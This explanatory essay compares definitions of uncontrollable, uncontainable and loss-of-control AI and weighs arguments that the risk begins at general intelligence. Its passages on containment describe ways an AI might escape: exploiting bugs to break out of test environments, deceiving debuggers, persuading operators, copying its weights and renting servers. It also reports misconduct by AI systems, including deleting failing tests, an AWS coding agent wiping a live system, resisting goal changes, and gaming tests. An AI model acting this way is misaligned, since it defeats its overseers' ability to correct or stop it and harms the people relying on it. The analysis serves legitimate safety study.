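# Uncontrollable and uncontainable AI: what the words mean and whether the line falls at general intelligence or earlier

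## What control, containment and general intelligence mean

People who warn of "uncontrollable" or "uncontainable" AI disagree about whether a system must be as capable as a person before nobody can stop it, or whether much simpler software can reach that point. This is partly because they disagree about the facts and partly because they use the words to mean different things.

The worry is nearly as old as the electronic computer. In a BBC radio talk, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, Turing (1951) imagined machines that think more intelligently than people, and doubted that human pride would survive even if people kept them subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments" (quoted in Wilks, 2019, *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*). Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, warned that a machine no more intelligent than its makers may work so fast that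 it finishes before they realize they should have interrupted it. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, described a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Such a machine could design still better machines, he wrote, so it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. These writers already differed on where the line falls, since Turing and Good had in mind machines above the human level and Wiener thought a machine could be dangerous well below it.

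### Models, agents and the machines they run on

An AI model is a program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Most models today consist of a network of simple processing nodes, and the strength of each connection between nodes is a number called a weight. During training, an algorithm, rather than a person, sets the weights by adjusting them repeatedly to improve the model's results on a very large set of examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. The first and largest stage of training alone occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Most of those chips are graphics processing units, or GPUs, which do many calculations at once.

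Training produces a file of numbers called weights. Anyone who has the file and suitable hardware can run the model without paying to train it again, which is why much of the argument about containment is about where the weights are. Some developers publish the weights for anyone to download, and these models are called open-weight. Others keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send requests to the model over the internet.

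An agent is a model connected to software, called scaffolding, that lets it act. The scaffolding gives the model a goal and a set of tools, such as a web browser or a command line. The model produces a next step, the scaffolding carries it out and returns the result, and the loop repeats, often for a long time without a person approving each step. The scaffolding may run on a laptop while the model runs in a data centre on another continent. If such an agent spreads from the laptop to other computers, the company that runs the model can still stop it by cutting off its access to the model. But if the agent has also copied the model's weights and found somewhere to run them, it no longer depends on that company.

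Finding somewhere to run them is not easy. Each weight usually takes half a byte to two bytes, so a model with a trillion weights fills roughly half a terabyte to two terabytes. A machine must hold nearly all of that in fast memory to answer at a useful speed, and a good graphics card in a home computer holds only a few tens of gigabytes. Running the model at that speed therefore usually takes a server with several data-centre GPUs, or a group of such servers, which are expensive and fairly conspicuous. Small models run on an ordinary laptop but are much less capable.

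Older kinds of self-copying software don't need such resources. A computer virus copies itself by attaching to other programs or files, and spreads when people run them or pass them on. A worm copies itself from machine to machine across a network without anyone's help. Either may take up only a few kilobytes and run on almost any computer of the type it was written for, and neither needs intelligence. They are the obvious candidates for "much simpler software" that nobody can stop.

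### Control, containment and alignment

People have control of a system when they can direct it, correct it or stop it. If someone asks an agent to sort her email and notices that it is deleting messages, she still has control if she can end the program. She has lost control when the program keeps running whatever she does.

An operator needs timely information as well as an off switch. Wiener pointed out that a person may have the power to change a machine's course but lack the information he needs to know when to do so. He imagined a bottle factory programmed to maximise output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsold stock before he learns that he should have halted production six months earlier. The owner could have stopped the machines at any time in those six months. Wiener compared the condition to ataxia, in which a patient has sound muscles but cannot stand because he cannot sense the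 position of his body. The problem is serious for fast software, because even an off switch that works perfectly does little good if the damage takes a second and the operator needs a minute to notice it.

Wiener also used the word more loosely. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, the checkers programs of his day could beat the people who had programmed them, and he wrote that such machines "escape from the completely effective control of the man who has made them". They escaped only in the sense that their makers could no longer foresee their moves, and those makers could still have turned them off. Present AI models are often unpredictable in this way, which is a reason to worry about control, but an unpredictable system may still be very easy to turn off.

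An AI system is contained if it stays on the machines that its operators chose for it. If a company tests an agent on a single computer with no network connection and wipes the disk in the evening, containment has held as long as no copy exists anywhere else. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines sandboxing, the nearest technical term, as restricting a system's ability to affect the outside world directly, for instance by limiting its internet access or the files it can open. The two ideas overlap, but containment concerns only where the program is. An agent with permission to send email can do harm far away and still be contained, because every part of it stays on the computer where its operators put it.

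Alignment concerns what a system is trying to do. In the simplest sense, a system is aligned when it pursues what its makers intend. If a programmer tells an agent to get a piece of software through its tests, an aligned agent repairs the software, while a misaligned one may delete the tests that fail. This simple definition leaves open whose intentions should count, since a bank-robbing program that does what a thief wrote it to do is aligned with the thief. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* allows for several answers in its definition of misalignment, including developers, users and society as a whole.

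Discussions of AI risk often run the three together, as if a system that fails on one count must fail on all of them. But any one can be present while the other two are missing:

- Control alone: students write a program that is meant to stay in their laboratory, and a mistake in it sends copies across the whole university network. Every copy still obeys a shutdown command, so the students can end the trouble in a minute. The program was neither contained nor doing what they intended.
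- Containment alone: a space probe has a fault in its software and points its camera at empty sky, and its radio receiver has failed, so no engineer can send a correction. The program will never leave the probe's computer.
- Alignment alone: a programmer releases a worm that repairs a security flaw on each machine it reaches, and gives it no off switch. It does just what its author wanted, on machines that nobody chose, and nobody can call it back.

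The worm illustrates a weakness in relying on alignment for safety. If its author has misjudged the repair, or changes his mind next year, the worm will cause trouble by continuing to pursue his original purpose. Control is valuable mainly because people who build systems make mistakes about what to ask for. If a system is well aligned, people have little reason to stop it even when they can, so many researchers hope alignment will make the harder forms of control less necessary. These arguments don't establish how capable a system must be before control fails.

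Containment also involves three separate questions: whether a program has got out, whether people could remove it, and whether it can defeat people who try to stop it. Evidence about one may be weak evidence about another. When a film leaks onto the internet, it is soon on so many private disks that the studio cannot delete every copy, though the film does nothing to protect itself. Published model weights are in much the same position. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers cannot recall an open-weight model after release, and this would be true even of a model that could only translate text. Conversely, a program that has spread to ten thousand machines may be easy to remove if they all accept the same security update. An agent's escape from a test environment, for example, proves that it got out, but not how long it would have lasted against people who were looking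 for it.

### General intelligence and superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly means AI that matches human ability across most cognitive tasks. There is no agreed definition more precise than that, and no accepted test. METR's *AGI*, an undated overview by an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, lists several definitions. The 2018 charter of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". METR uses the term only for AI that can do nearly all non-physical work as well as an expert, including difficult projects that last for months.

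*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes its standard from psychology instead. It counts a machine as AGI if it equals or surpasses the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Hendrycks and colleagues divide cognition into ten abilities, including reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, several kinds of memory, and speed, and they adapt psychologists' tests for people to machines. Each ability counts for a tenth of the total, and 100% is AGI. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. Both scored zero for storing new long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total can mislead, since a system with 90% overall and zero for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia that severely limited it in practice.

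The same machine can count as AGI under one of these definitions and not under another. OpenAI's requires autonomy and counts valuable work. The psychological one does not require the system to act on its own. It also leaves out physical skill and deliberately leaves out economic value, because a narrow product such as the iPhone can earn billions. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of such definitions, criticises the psychological definition for not stating whether good performance on request is enough. If it is, a model that passed every test when prompted but otherwise sat idle would meet Hendrycks and his colleagues' definition but not the one in OpenAI's charter. The standard of skill also differs, since METR's expert knows much more about any given job than a well-educated adult does.

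Other researchers have tried to avoid a single threshold. Google DeepMind's 2023 framework, as METR describes it, has five levels, from "Emerging", roughly equal to an unskilled person at non-physical tasks, to "Superhuman", better than every skilled person. It put the ChatGPT of that time at the lowest level. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way, so it rejects humans as the standard and proposes measuring how fast a system adapts to new tasks. The variety of standards helps explain why people dispute whether AGI has already arrived.

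Superintelligence is a higher bar, and writers agree more on what it means. AISafety.info, a website of introductory articles, uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in almost every field that matters. DeepMind's top level is slightly less demanding, since a system could reach it by beating the best people by a small margin. Both definitions cover nearly the whole range of human thought, so a program that is unbeatable at chess but useless at everything else falls far short.

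These definitions all describe how well a system performs, and none mentions how hard it would be to stop, though the two are easy to confuse. Hendrycks and colleagues separate them by listing, alongside AGI and superintelligence, a "Self-Sustaining AI" that can operate by itself indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its existence, and that may arrive before or after AGI. This is much closer to what people fear when they talk about an AI that nobody can turn off. It would also require quite different abilities from those in a test for a well-educated adult. Skill at breaking into computers would plainly help such a system, but it is hard to see why it would need to keep a musical beat or follow the plot of a film, both of which count towards the AGI score. The harder question is how much else it would need, and whether those abilities would add up to general intelligence after all.

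## How "uncontrollable" and "uncontainable" AI have been defined

Some published definitions of uncontrollable AI describe a system that defeats people who oppose it. Others cover any AI that nobody controls, whether or not it resisted, and the broadest would include software that a technician could quickly switch off.

### Defeating nearly all human measures

The German writer Karl von Wendt proposed one of the more demanding definitions in 2022. He calls an AI uncontrollable if it can get around or counter nearly every measure people take to correct its decisions or limit its influence on the world. He pictures an AI working towards one state of the world while people prefer another and try to change its decisions or stop it from acting, for instance by turning it off. If the AI can bring about its preferred state anyway, it is uncontrollable.

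This definition concerns an ability, so an AI could meet it without having disobeyed anyone. The words "nearly all" leave room for some extreme remedy, such as destroying every data centre on a continent, though von Wendt does not say how much room. Whether an AI meets the definition also depends on its opponents. A system that could outmanoeuvre a small company might lose to a government willing to cut the power to a city. Von Wendt accepts this. He requires only that the AI have enough skill to beat the people actually opposing it, so he denies that it must have general intelligence.

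### Yampolskiy's four kinds of control

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, uses the same word for a much weaker condition. Yampolskiy (2022), in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes four kinds of control by how a self-driving car might respond to a passenger who wants it to stop:

- Explicit control: the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway, because it takes the words almost literally.
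- Implicit control: the car applies some common sense and stops at the first safe place, perhaps on the hard shoulder.
- Aligned control: the car's software infers that the passenger probably needs a toilet, and pulls in at the next rest stop.
- Delegated control: the car waits for no order at all. It drives to a gym, because by its own estimate the passenger would benefit from a workout.

He argues that none of the four can guarantee people both control and safety, writing that "Humanity is either protected or respected, but not both." Explicit control leads to a paradox when someone orders a perfectly obedient AI to "Disobey!" If the AI obeys, it must disobey, and if it disobeys, it has failed to follow the order. Delegated control fails because the AI makes the decisions. He reasons that a superintelligent adviser would be of little use unless its values improved on ours, so its values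 would differ from ours and it would end up imposing them. Implicit and aligned control lie between these extremes and trade some control for some safety.

The paradox is valid, but it applies to anyone who tries to obey. A soldier whose sergeant orders him to "Disobey!" faces the same problem, yet the sergeant can still lock him up. All four kinds of control concern how an AI interprets what people want, not whether the passenger can shut off the car. Yampolskiy treats shut-off switches and restricted environments separately, as capability control, and regards them as temporary measures at best.

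Yampolskiy concludes that people cannot be 100% certain of having both complete control and complete safety. An AI that followed 999 of every 1,000 orders, and that anyone could unplug, would therefore be uncontrollable in his sense but far from uncontrollable in von Wendt's. Much of the apparent agreement that advanced AI would be "uncontrollable" may come from people switching between these two senses without noticing.

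Yampolskiy treats containment as separate from control. In *Impossibility Results in AI*, a survey of things that AI or its makers provably cannot do, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) list "uncontainability" and "uncontrollability" as different results. They mark uncontainability as proven, but for uncontrollability they claim only a loose proof "under degenerate conditions", meaning extreme or artificial cases. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) had already argued for uncontainability in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*. They reasoned that strict containment would require simulating a superintelligence on an input that might be as complex as the state of the world, and that this is impossible even in theory. In the later journal version, they call total containment "in principle, impossible".

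The word "containment" has an unusual meaning in this argument. The claim is closer to "nobody can guarantee that a superintelligence will behave well" than to "nobody can keep it on its machines", because simulating a program would help someone predict what it will do but isn't necessary to keep it on one computer.

### Definitions written for policy

Policy documents usually use the term "loss of control", which describes an event rather than a system's ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* applies the term when nobody controls some general-purpose AI any longer and "regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible".

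The 2025 edition ended differently, with scenarios that had "no clear path to regaining control", as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025). The change affects which incidents count. Suppose an AI has spread so widely that only a month-long shutdown of the internet would remove it. The 2025 wording seems to leave this case out because the path to regaining control is clear, while the 2026 wording includes it because taking that path would be enormously costly. Now suppose that on Monday nobody knows how to stop an AI, and on Tuesday an engineer finds a cheap fix. The 2025 wording covers the situation on Monday, but the 2026 wording never does, because regaining control was cheap all along, even though nobody could have known this on Monday.

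Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, bases an emergency plan on the two halves of the new wording. Governments need a plan for regaining control where that would be extremely costly, but where it would be impossible, only prevention helps. He also argues that people can move cases from one group to the other. For example, if engineers fit power stations with physical shutdown controls that only a human can operate, people may be able to stop an otherwise unstoppable AI, though at great cost. If he is right, whether regaining control is impossible depends on how well the world is defended as well as on the AI itself.

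The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, which accompanies the EU's AI Act, sets a lower threshold for loss of control. As Barrett and colleagues quote it, the code refers to risks from "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It lists possible causes, including misalignment, deception, self-replication and resistance to goal changes. It does not mention the cost of regaining control.

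Experts from universities, AI companies and independent organisations signed another definition at the 2025 International Dialogues on AI Safety in Shanghai. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) quote it as covering general-purpose AI that has escaped everyone's control, "posing catastrophic and existential risks". This is nearly the same as the Safety Report's definition, except that it has a condition about harm instead of one about regaining control. An AI that had permanently escaped everyone's control but posed no such risks would therefore meet the Safety Report's definition but not the Shanghai one.

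Stix and colleagues reviewed many such definitions and found no consensus. At one end, the Gladstone Action Plan, a 2024 policy report, describes an AI "so capable that it escapes all human efforts to contain its impact". At the other, a bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal includes in its list of loss-of-control scenarios an AI that merely "operates beyond the scope intended by human designers or operators".

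An incident from December 2025 shows how far apart the broadest and narrowest definitions are. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) reports that an Amazon Web Services coding agent was given a routine bug to fix and instead deleted and rebuilt the live system, which caused a 13-hour outage. The senators' wording plausibly covers this, but the Safety Report's does so only if a day's disruption counts as an extreme cost, and the Gladstone plan's clearly does not.

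### Where the definitions differ

The definitions vary partly because most of these documents leave "control" itself undefined. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) criticize this omission in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* and propose defining control as the ability to set goals and reach them. Brcic and Yampolskiy had already defined it, saying that one system controls another if the first can influence the second to bring about the states of the world that the first desires. The rest rely on the word's ordinary meaning, which is imprecise.

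The definitions differ on who has to lose control. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) define it in terms of the developer's control. They adapt Yampolskiy's scheme, set aside explicit and delegated control because both have serious problems, and hold that control has failed when developers can no longer "reliably predict or steer an AI system's behavior". Under the Safety Report and the Shanghai statement, control is lost only when nobody has it. If a criminal gang steals a model and uses it for fraud, and the model does whatever the gang asks, the developer has lost control of that copy but the gang has gained it. This would be a loss of control under the literal wording of Uuk and colleagues' definition, but not under the Safety Report's. The EU Code refers only to "humans", which could mean the people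 responsible for the model or people in general. Von Wendt means whoever is trying to stop the AI. Chin and colleagues conclude that control is always relative to some person or group, so the same event can leave one party in control and another without it.

The definitions also vary in how much must go wrong. Von Wendt requires nearly all measures to fail, including the off switch. The EU Code joins three abilities with "or", so losing any one is enough. People who can shut a model down at any moment but cannot reliably direct it would meet this definition. Nearly every current model occasionally fails to follow directions, so how much the definition covers depends on how strictly one reads "reliably". Uuk and colleagues' definition raises a similar difficulty because it mentions prediction alongside steering. If unpredictability were enough, Wiener's checkers programs would qualify even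 though he could have unplugged them. For Yampolskiy, a single order that an AI cannot obey is enough to show that control is incomplete.

Only the Safety Report explicitly addresses how long a loss of control must last, and its condition is how hard control is to regain rather than how much time passes. An AI that operated outside human control for a decade would not qualify if someone could easily have stopped it at any time. The EU Code and the Shanghai statement don't mention recovery, and Stix and colleagues note that the Code does not necessarily treat a loss of control as irreversible. A model that ignored its shutdown command for an hour could therefore fall under the Code. Von Wendt's contest lasts until the AI achieves its goal, which might take a minute or many years.

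Definitions differ on whether the AI must resist human control or whether it is enough that nobody can reach it. Von Wendt's definition requires resistance. The Safety Report and the Shanghai statement require only that people lose control, and the EU Code mentions resistance only as one possible cause. According to Stix and colleagues, nuclear regulators already use "loss of control" both for a runaway chain reaction, as at Chernobyl, and for licensed radioactive material that has gone missing. The missing material is out of control because nobody knows where it is, even though it resists no one.

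Gruetzemacher thinks deliberate and accidental loss of control call for separate emergency plans. In the deliberate kind, which he calls adversarial, an AI undermines the people in charge. In the accidental kind, no AI opposes them, but they may depend on AI too heavily to switch it off, or many AI agents may interact too fast for anyone to step in. Automatic circuit breakers suit an accident, because breaking the connections that sustain the problem stops it. An adversary adapts, so the response has to escalate. He admits that some cases would mix the two.

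The Safety Report, the EU Code and the Shanghai statement all refer to *general-purpose* AI, which means AI that can do many kinds of task, whether or not it does them as well as a person. Today's chatbots are general-purpose, so using these definitions doesn't commit anyone to drawing the line at AGI. The definitions do exclude narrow systems, however. An AI whose only skill is breaking into computers would fall outside all three, even if it spread across the world and everyone who tried to remove it failed. This seems a strange result for definitions meant to identify AI that people cannot stop.

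Other definitions assume some degree of intelligence. Yampolskiy defines the control problem as how humanity can stay safely in control "while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence", and he studies self-improving superintelligence because it is the worst case. He argues that a solution for the worst case would also handle the easier ones. That is reasonable, but lesser systems may be easy to control even if nobody can fully control a superintelligence. Yampolskiy himself says that a program for playing tic-tac-toe is "in every sense fully controllable". Stuart Russell, another computer scientist, requires only a "sufficiently capable machine", a phrase quoted by Stix and colleagues that does not specify how capable is sufficient.

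### Three invented cases

It is easier to see what these definitions do by applying them to particular cases:

- The copying program. A student writes a few kilobytes of code that does nothing except copy itself. It is now on a million machines with a million different owners, some of whom have forgotten that the machines exist. Anyone who finds a copy can delete it in seconds.
- The AI on the server. An AI runs on one server at a known address and has never copied itself anywhere. Its operators want to change its goal. It has reversed every correction, and it has persuaded or tricked every engineer who came to switch it off.
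- The released model. A company publishes the weights of an ordinary chatbot, then regrets it. Thousands of strangers have the file and will not give it back. Each of them can close the program whenever he likes.

| Definition | Copying program | AI on the server | Released model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Wendt: defeats nearly all human measures | No. It does nothing to oppose deletion | Yes | No. Each copy stops when its user closes it |
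| Yampolskiy: not completely controllable | No. People can check in advance exactly what it will do | Yes | Yes, but so was the same model before its release |
| Alfonseca and colleagues: total containment impossible | Outside the claim, which concerns superintelligence | Only if the AI is superintelligent | Outside the claim |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | No. It is not general-purpose AI | Yes, if it is general-purpose | No. Its users control their copies, though recall is impossible |
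| EU Code of Practice | No. It is not a general-purpose AI model | Yes, if it is general-purpose | Unclear. The developer cannot shut it down, but each user can |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety (2025) | No. It is not general-purpose AI and threatens no catastrophe | Only if it is general-purpose and poses catastrophic risks | No. Its users control their copies |
| Uuk and colleagues: developers cannot predict or steer it | No. It is not general-purpose AI | Yes, if it is general-purpose | Yes, read literally. The developer cannot steer other people's copies |
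| Uncontained: out, and beyond anyone's power to remove | Yes | No | Yes |
| Uncontainable: people cannot keep it in, or bring it back, at a price they would accept | Depends on the price | Quite possibly, though it has never left | Not before release, but yes since |

The definitions of control and of loss of control all exclude the copying program, however persistent it is, and most do so because it is not the right sort of AI. That will seem right to someone who worries about AI overpowering people, but someone who worries about software that nobody can remove will find that the definitions leave out the clearest example.

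### Uncontained, uncontainable and uncontrollable

A program is "uncontained" if copies are currently running or stored where nobody has the power to remove them. A program that has escaped but is still easy to delete everywhere is not uncontained. A program is "uncontainable" if people could not keep it on the machines they chose, or could not return it to them, without losses they would find unacceptable. It is "uncontrollable", in von Wendt's sense, if it can defeat nearly everyone who tries to correct or limit it.

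To show that a program was uncontainable from the start, one would need to show that reasonable precautions would have failed, not just that it escaped. A prisoner who walks out through a door that a guard forgot to lock is at large, but the prison could have held him. Similarly, the company could have kept the released model on its own servers for as long as it maintained its security, and the file became uncontainable only when the company published it. The AI on the server has stayed in one place but may still be uncontainable, because if it can talk any engineer out of switching it off, it could probably talk one into copying it.

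That example also suggests that an uncontrollable AI is likely to be uncontainable too, but that the reverse inference is much weaker. An AI that could defeat nearly all human measures could presumably defeat those meant to contain it, unless no other machine could run it. But a program can become impossible to recall merely by being small, widely copied and of no interest to the people whose machines it is on.

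Writers on the subject sometimes draw the reverse inference, from uncontainable to uncontrollable. Yampolskiy quotes a short proof that the "global" control problem, keeping every advanced AI everywhere under human control, has no solution. In the proof, someone strips the safeguards from an AI that experts have proven safe and distributes the result "in a way that can not be retracted", so an unsafe version is available to anyone. The argument depends entirely on the distribution and would work equally well for a chess program. It gives a reason to think that some software is uncontainable once people have released it, but doesn't suggest that the software would win a conflict with people.

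"Uncontainable" is a matter of degree because it depends on how much people would sacrifice to remove a program. In the worst cases Gruetzemacher contemplates, governments shut down power and industrial production and accept catastrophic damage to prevent something worse. Nobody would do that to remove the student's copying program, so it may survive for decades because it is harmless. If it began to wipe hospital records, people would accept far more disruption to remove it, and it might turn out to be containable. The survival of a nuisance is poor evidence that people could not remove a serious threat of the same technical kind. A capable AI might also make itself harder to remove, for instance by hiding dormant copies, a possibility that Gruetzemacher raises. Whether people could contain it would then depend on its abilities as well as on how much they feared it.

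## The case for drawing the line at general intelligence or above

The simplest position is that AI becomes uncontrollable only once it has general intelligence. On this view, less capable software may escape, spread and do a great deal of damage, but people will eventually bring it under control. No single author makes the whole argument, but several make parts of it.

The argument begins with how people beat ordinary malicious software. A worm gets into computers through a particular flaw. Engineers take a copy apart, find the flaw and repair it, and the worm's attack then stops working. A worm that can change its method of attack takes longer to beat, but the same approach works if it has only a limited number of methods.

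Now suppose an escaped program understands its situation as well as the engineers do, so they have to start again each time they block it. When they repair the flaw, it looks for another. If it can't find one, it telephones an employee, claims to be from the IT department and asks for a password. If a bank freezes the account it uses to rent servers, the program pays someone to open another.

This understanding has to be broad because the defenders choose how to fight. They can use software, call the police, sue a hosting company or cut a cable. If a program were brilliant at breaking into computers but had no understanding of what technicians do, a technician would eventually stop it. On this view, only a system with abilities about as broad as its pursuers' could turn an escape into a lasting loss of control.

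### Containing a system that understands its container

Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) describe this ability to change approach in some detail in *The AGI Containment Problem*. They argue that an AGI that understands its situation can devise ways to avoid or get around the off switch, which people often see as a reassuring safeguard.

Their main example is an AGI whose only goal is a high score at Super Mario Brothers. It tries running and jumping, then exploits the game's bugs, which are simply part of its world. Human players have already used such bugs to run their own code inside the game. The AGI could do the same and set its score to 2³¹ − 1, about 2.1 billion, the largest number that fits in the score field. But the software that reports the score to the AGI may have room for a larger number, so it looks for a flaw there too and ends up running code on the server itself. It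 may then discover people, the internet and many other games of Mario with low scores that it could raise.

The two break-outs in this story require only skill at finding bugs. General understanding matters afterwards, when the system learns there is a world outside the server and works out what to do about it.

Babcock and colleagues expect AGIs with many other goals, though not all, to behave similarly. A system that knows it is being tested will probably want to pass, even if it lacks the property being tested. It will probably also want to take over the test environment and, if it guesses that an outside world exists, to copy itself there. Researchers learn a system's abilities and goals mainly by testing it, so "the tests that would reveal whether testing is safe are not necessarily safe themselves." Researchers may not realize that they need to be careful, because the first human-level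 system could emerge unexpectedly from a design meant for narrower tasks.

Security researchers already build containers for studying malicious software, which Babcock and colleagues consider the closest existing practice to containing an AGI. But an AGI container must do more than keep the program from escaping. It must prevent the AGI from altering logs or deceiving a debugger, so that a programmer who inspects the system sees the real computation. It needs tripwires, which are automatic checks that halt the program if it misbehaves, and the AGI must be unable to remove them or study them closely. It must also let researchers restore the hardware to its original state after each test. Disconnecting the machine from the internet does none of these things. In 2016 no available software met all the requirements, though Babcock and colleagues thought that combining several imperfect layers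 could help considerably.

An AI could also escape by persuading the people running the test to release it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, once played a confined AGI in a role-playing experiment and talked other players into releasing him, although they stood to gain money by refusing. Others have repeated the result. This is fairly weak evidence, since the players knew they weren't really releasing anything dangerous, although Yudkowsky had only human powers of persuasion.

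Operators could limit the risk by letting the AGI answer only a few multiple-choice questions. Babcock and colleagues call this heavy containment, because it makes the system much less useful and much harder to study. An accessible power switch is light containment, which has almost no effect on either. The philosopher David Chalmers pointed out in *The Singularity* (2010) that a perfectly sealed system would be pointless, because people could not even observe it. To benefit from an AGI, people must therefore let some information out, and a sufficiently clever system might exploit whatever channel they leave open.

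In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017), the same three authors agree with the critics that containment is not a long-term solution. They want it only to hold an AGI while researchers develop one that needs no container because it has learned human values and helps its makers correct its faults. They searched a public database of security flaws and found that every major product for isolating programs that they checked had had a critical flaw within two years. They wrote that people could probably find and fix all the flaws easy enough for a human to find, but that there was no reason to think any of these products would ever hold a smarter-than-human system.

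That reasoning seems to put the limit of containment somewhat above the human level, which is too optimistic in practice. Defenders should be able to hold a system no cleverer than a human if they have fixed every flaw a human could find, but a single missed flaw may be enough for it to escape. Human hackers often get into well-defended computers for this reason, and a human-level system might get out in the same way.

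### Autonomy, generality and intelligence together

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) splits AGI into three properties: autonomy (acting without supervision), generality (breadth of scope), and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). He thinks the greatest danger comes from having all three to a high degree, a combination he says only humans currently have.

A system that lacks generality, autonomy or competence would be easier to control. A top chess program makes moves that nobody can predict, but it only plays chess, whereas people can't predict even what kind of thing a general system will do. A general system without autonomy waits for someone to tell it what to do, and that person can stop asking. An autonomous system that isn't very competent will soon make a mistake.

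Aguirre illustrates the last point with arithmetic. A system that gets each step right 97% of the time would complete a 20-step task about half the time (0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.54). At 90% per step, it would succeed only about 12% of the time. An escaped program would have to do many things in a row, such as finding a server, paying for it, copying itself there, hiding the payment and moving on when someone noticed. It could recover from some mistakes, but only if it understood what had gone wrong, which again is more likely for a system with broad understanding.

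Aguirre concludes that people can safely build very powerful "Tool AI" as long as it doesn't combine all three of autonomy, generality and intelligence. But autonomy is easier to add than the other two. Generality and intelligence come from expensive training, while Aguirre notes that a software wrapper can turn a language model into an agent. If a company releases a general and intelligent model that acts only when instructed, someone outside the company can quickly make it autonomous.

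### An AGI at large

AI Frontiers' *Uncontained AGI Would Replace Humanity* (2025) applies similar reasoning to an AGI that a company publishes, or that somebody steals or leaks. People would first remove its safeguards, using the same kind of training that instils them. Users did this to Llama 2, Meta's open-weight model, for about $200 in server fees. The AGI could then open cryptocurrency wallets, make payments and rent servers for copies of itself without human oversight. It would also be clever enough to hide and defend itself. The essay compares such an AGI to cane toads, zebra mussels and kudzu (a fast-growing vine), invasive species that are extremely hard to remove once they have established themselves in a place without natural defences.

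An uncontainable AI would resemble an invasive species in some ways, but the comparison doesn't support drawing the line at AGI. Cane toads are not clever, and kudzu has no brain. They are hard to remove because they multiply quickly and people will pay only so much to get rid of them. If anything, they suggest that a program could become uncontainable without any intelligence. A defender of the line can reply that cane toads don't outwit people, who still control most of what happens around the toads and could wipe them out locally if desperate enough. An AGI would be different because it would respond to the attempt.

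AI Frontiers also acknowledges that a precursor of AGI might copy its own weights to the outside world. This fits the main argument, which is only that an escape is unlikely to last unless the system can deal with whatever people do next.

### AGI or superintelligence?

These writers disagree about where the line falls. AI Frontiers puts it at AGI, provided the AGI gets out. It argues that a released AGI would be uncontrolled at once and uncontrollable soon afterwards, but that people could in principle build AGI and stay in charge if they did it slowly, deliberately and through international cooperation.

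Barten and Yampolskiy (2023), in *Why Uncontrollable AI Looks More Likely Than Ever*, also start with AGI, but their argument depends on self-improvement. An AGI would be better than people at AI research, so it could improve itself repeatedly. They write that once an AI has a goal and has begun to improve itself, nobody knows how to adjust the goal. The AI should be expected to resist, because a new goal would make it less likely to achieve its present one. On this account, AGI is the point at which people should worry, and they lose control at some stage of the self-improvement that follows.

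*On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) considers only its worst case, a self-improving superintelligence. It therefore does not establish whether control fails at the human level or far above it, though people often cite it for the claim that AGI is uncontrollable.

Aguirre thinks that whether people can control an AI depends on how capable it is. In *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, a chapter of his essay, he predicts that people will lose control of at least some AGI systems. But he grants that there is a case for thinking that general AI at about the level of a human expert could be manageable, even if it were autonomous. The world already contains many clever people with plans of their own, and they are more or less manageable. This is a large concession, perhaps too large. Human experts get tired, can't copy themselves, and are fairly easy to find. Aguirre himself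 lists tirelessness, speed and copying among the advantages a machine of equal skill would have.

He does not expect AI to stay at that level, because competition and self-improvement would push it further. He is certain that people could not control superintelligence, and compares a person in charge of one to a fern in charge of General Motors. Even if the company's bylaws required it to obey the fern, the two differ so much in speed and range of action that the word "control" would hardly apply. He supports this with Ashby's law of requisite variety, a principle from the study of control systems which says, roughly, that a controller must be able to vary in as many ways as the thing it controls.

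Ashby's law is a good reason to doubt that people could steer a superintelligence in detail, but a weaker reason to think they could not stop one, since stopping a machine may take only one control. A driver needs a steering wheel, pedals and good eyesight to get a car across a city, but a wheel clamp is enough to keep it where it is. To be uncontrollable in von Wendt's sense, a superintelligence would also have to defeat attempts to stop it. Aguirre answers that it would foresee such an attempt and prevent it, but this depends on its abilities and opportunities rather than on the number of controls.

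By "full" AGI, Aguirre means AI that performs essentially every human cognitive task at least as well as the top experts, which he points out no human can do. Much of what he says about AGI is therefore about something closer to what other writers call superintelligence, and his warnings about full AGI may not apply to a machine that is only as capable as an ordinary colleague.

### Sufficient or necessary?

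These arguments describe what general intelligence would allow a system to do, but they don't show that a system needs general intelligence to do it.

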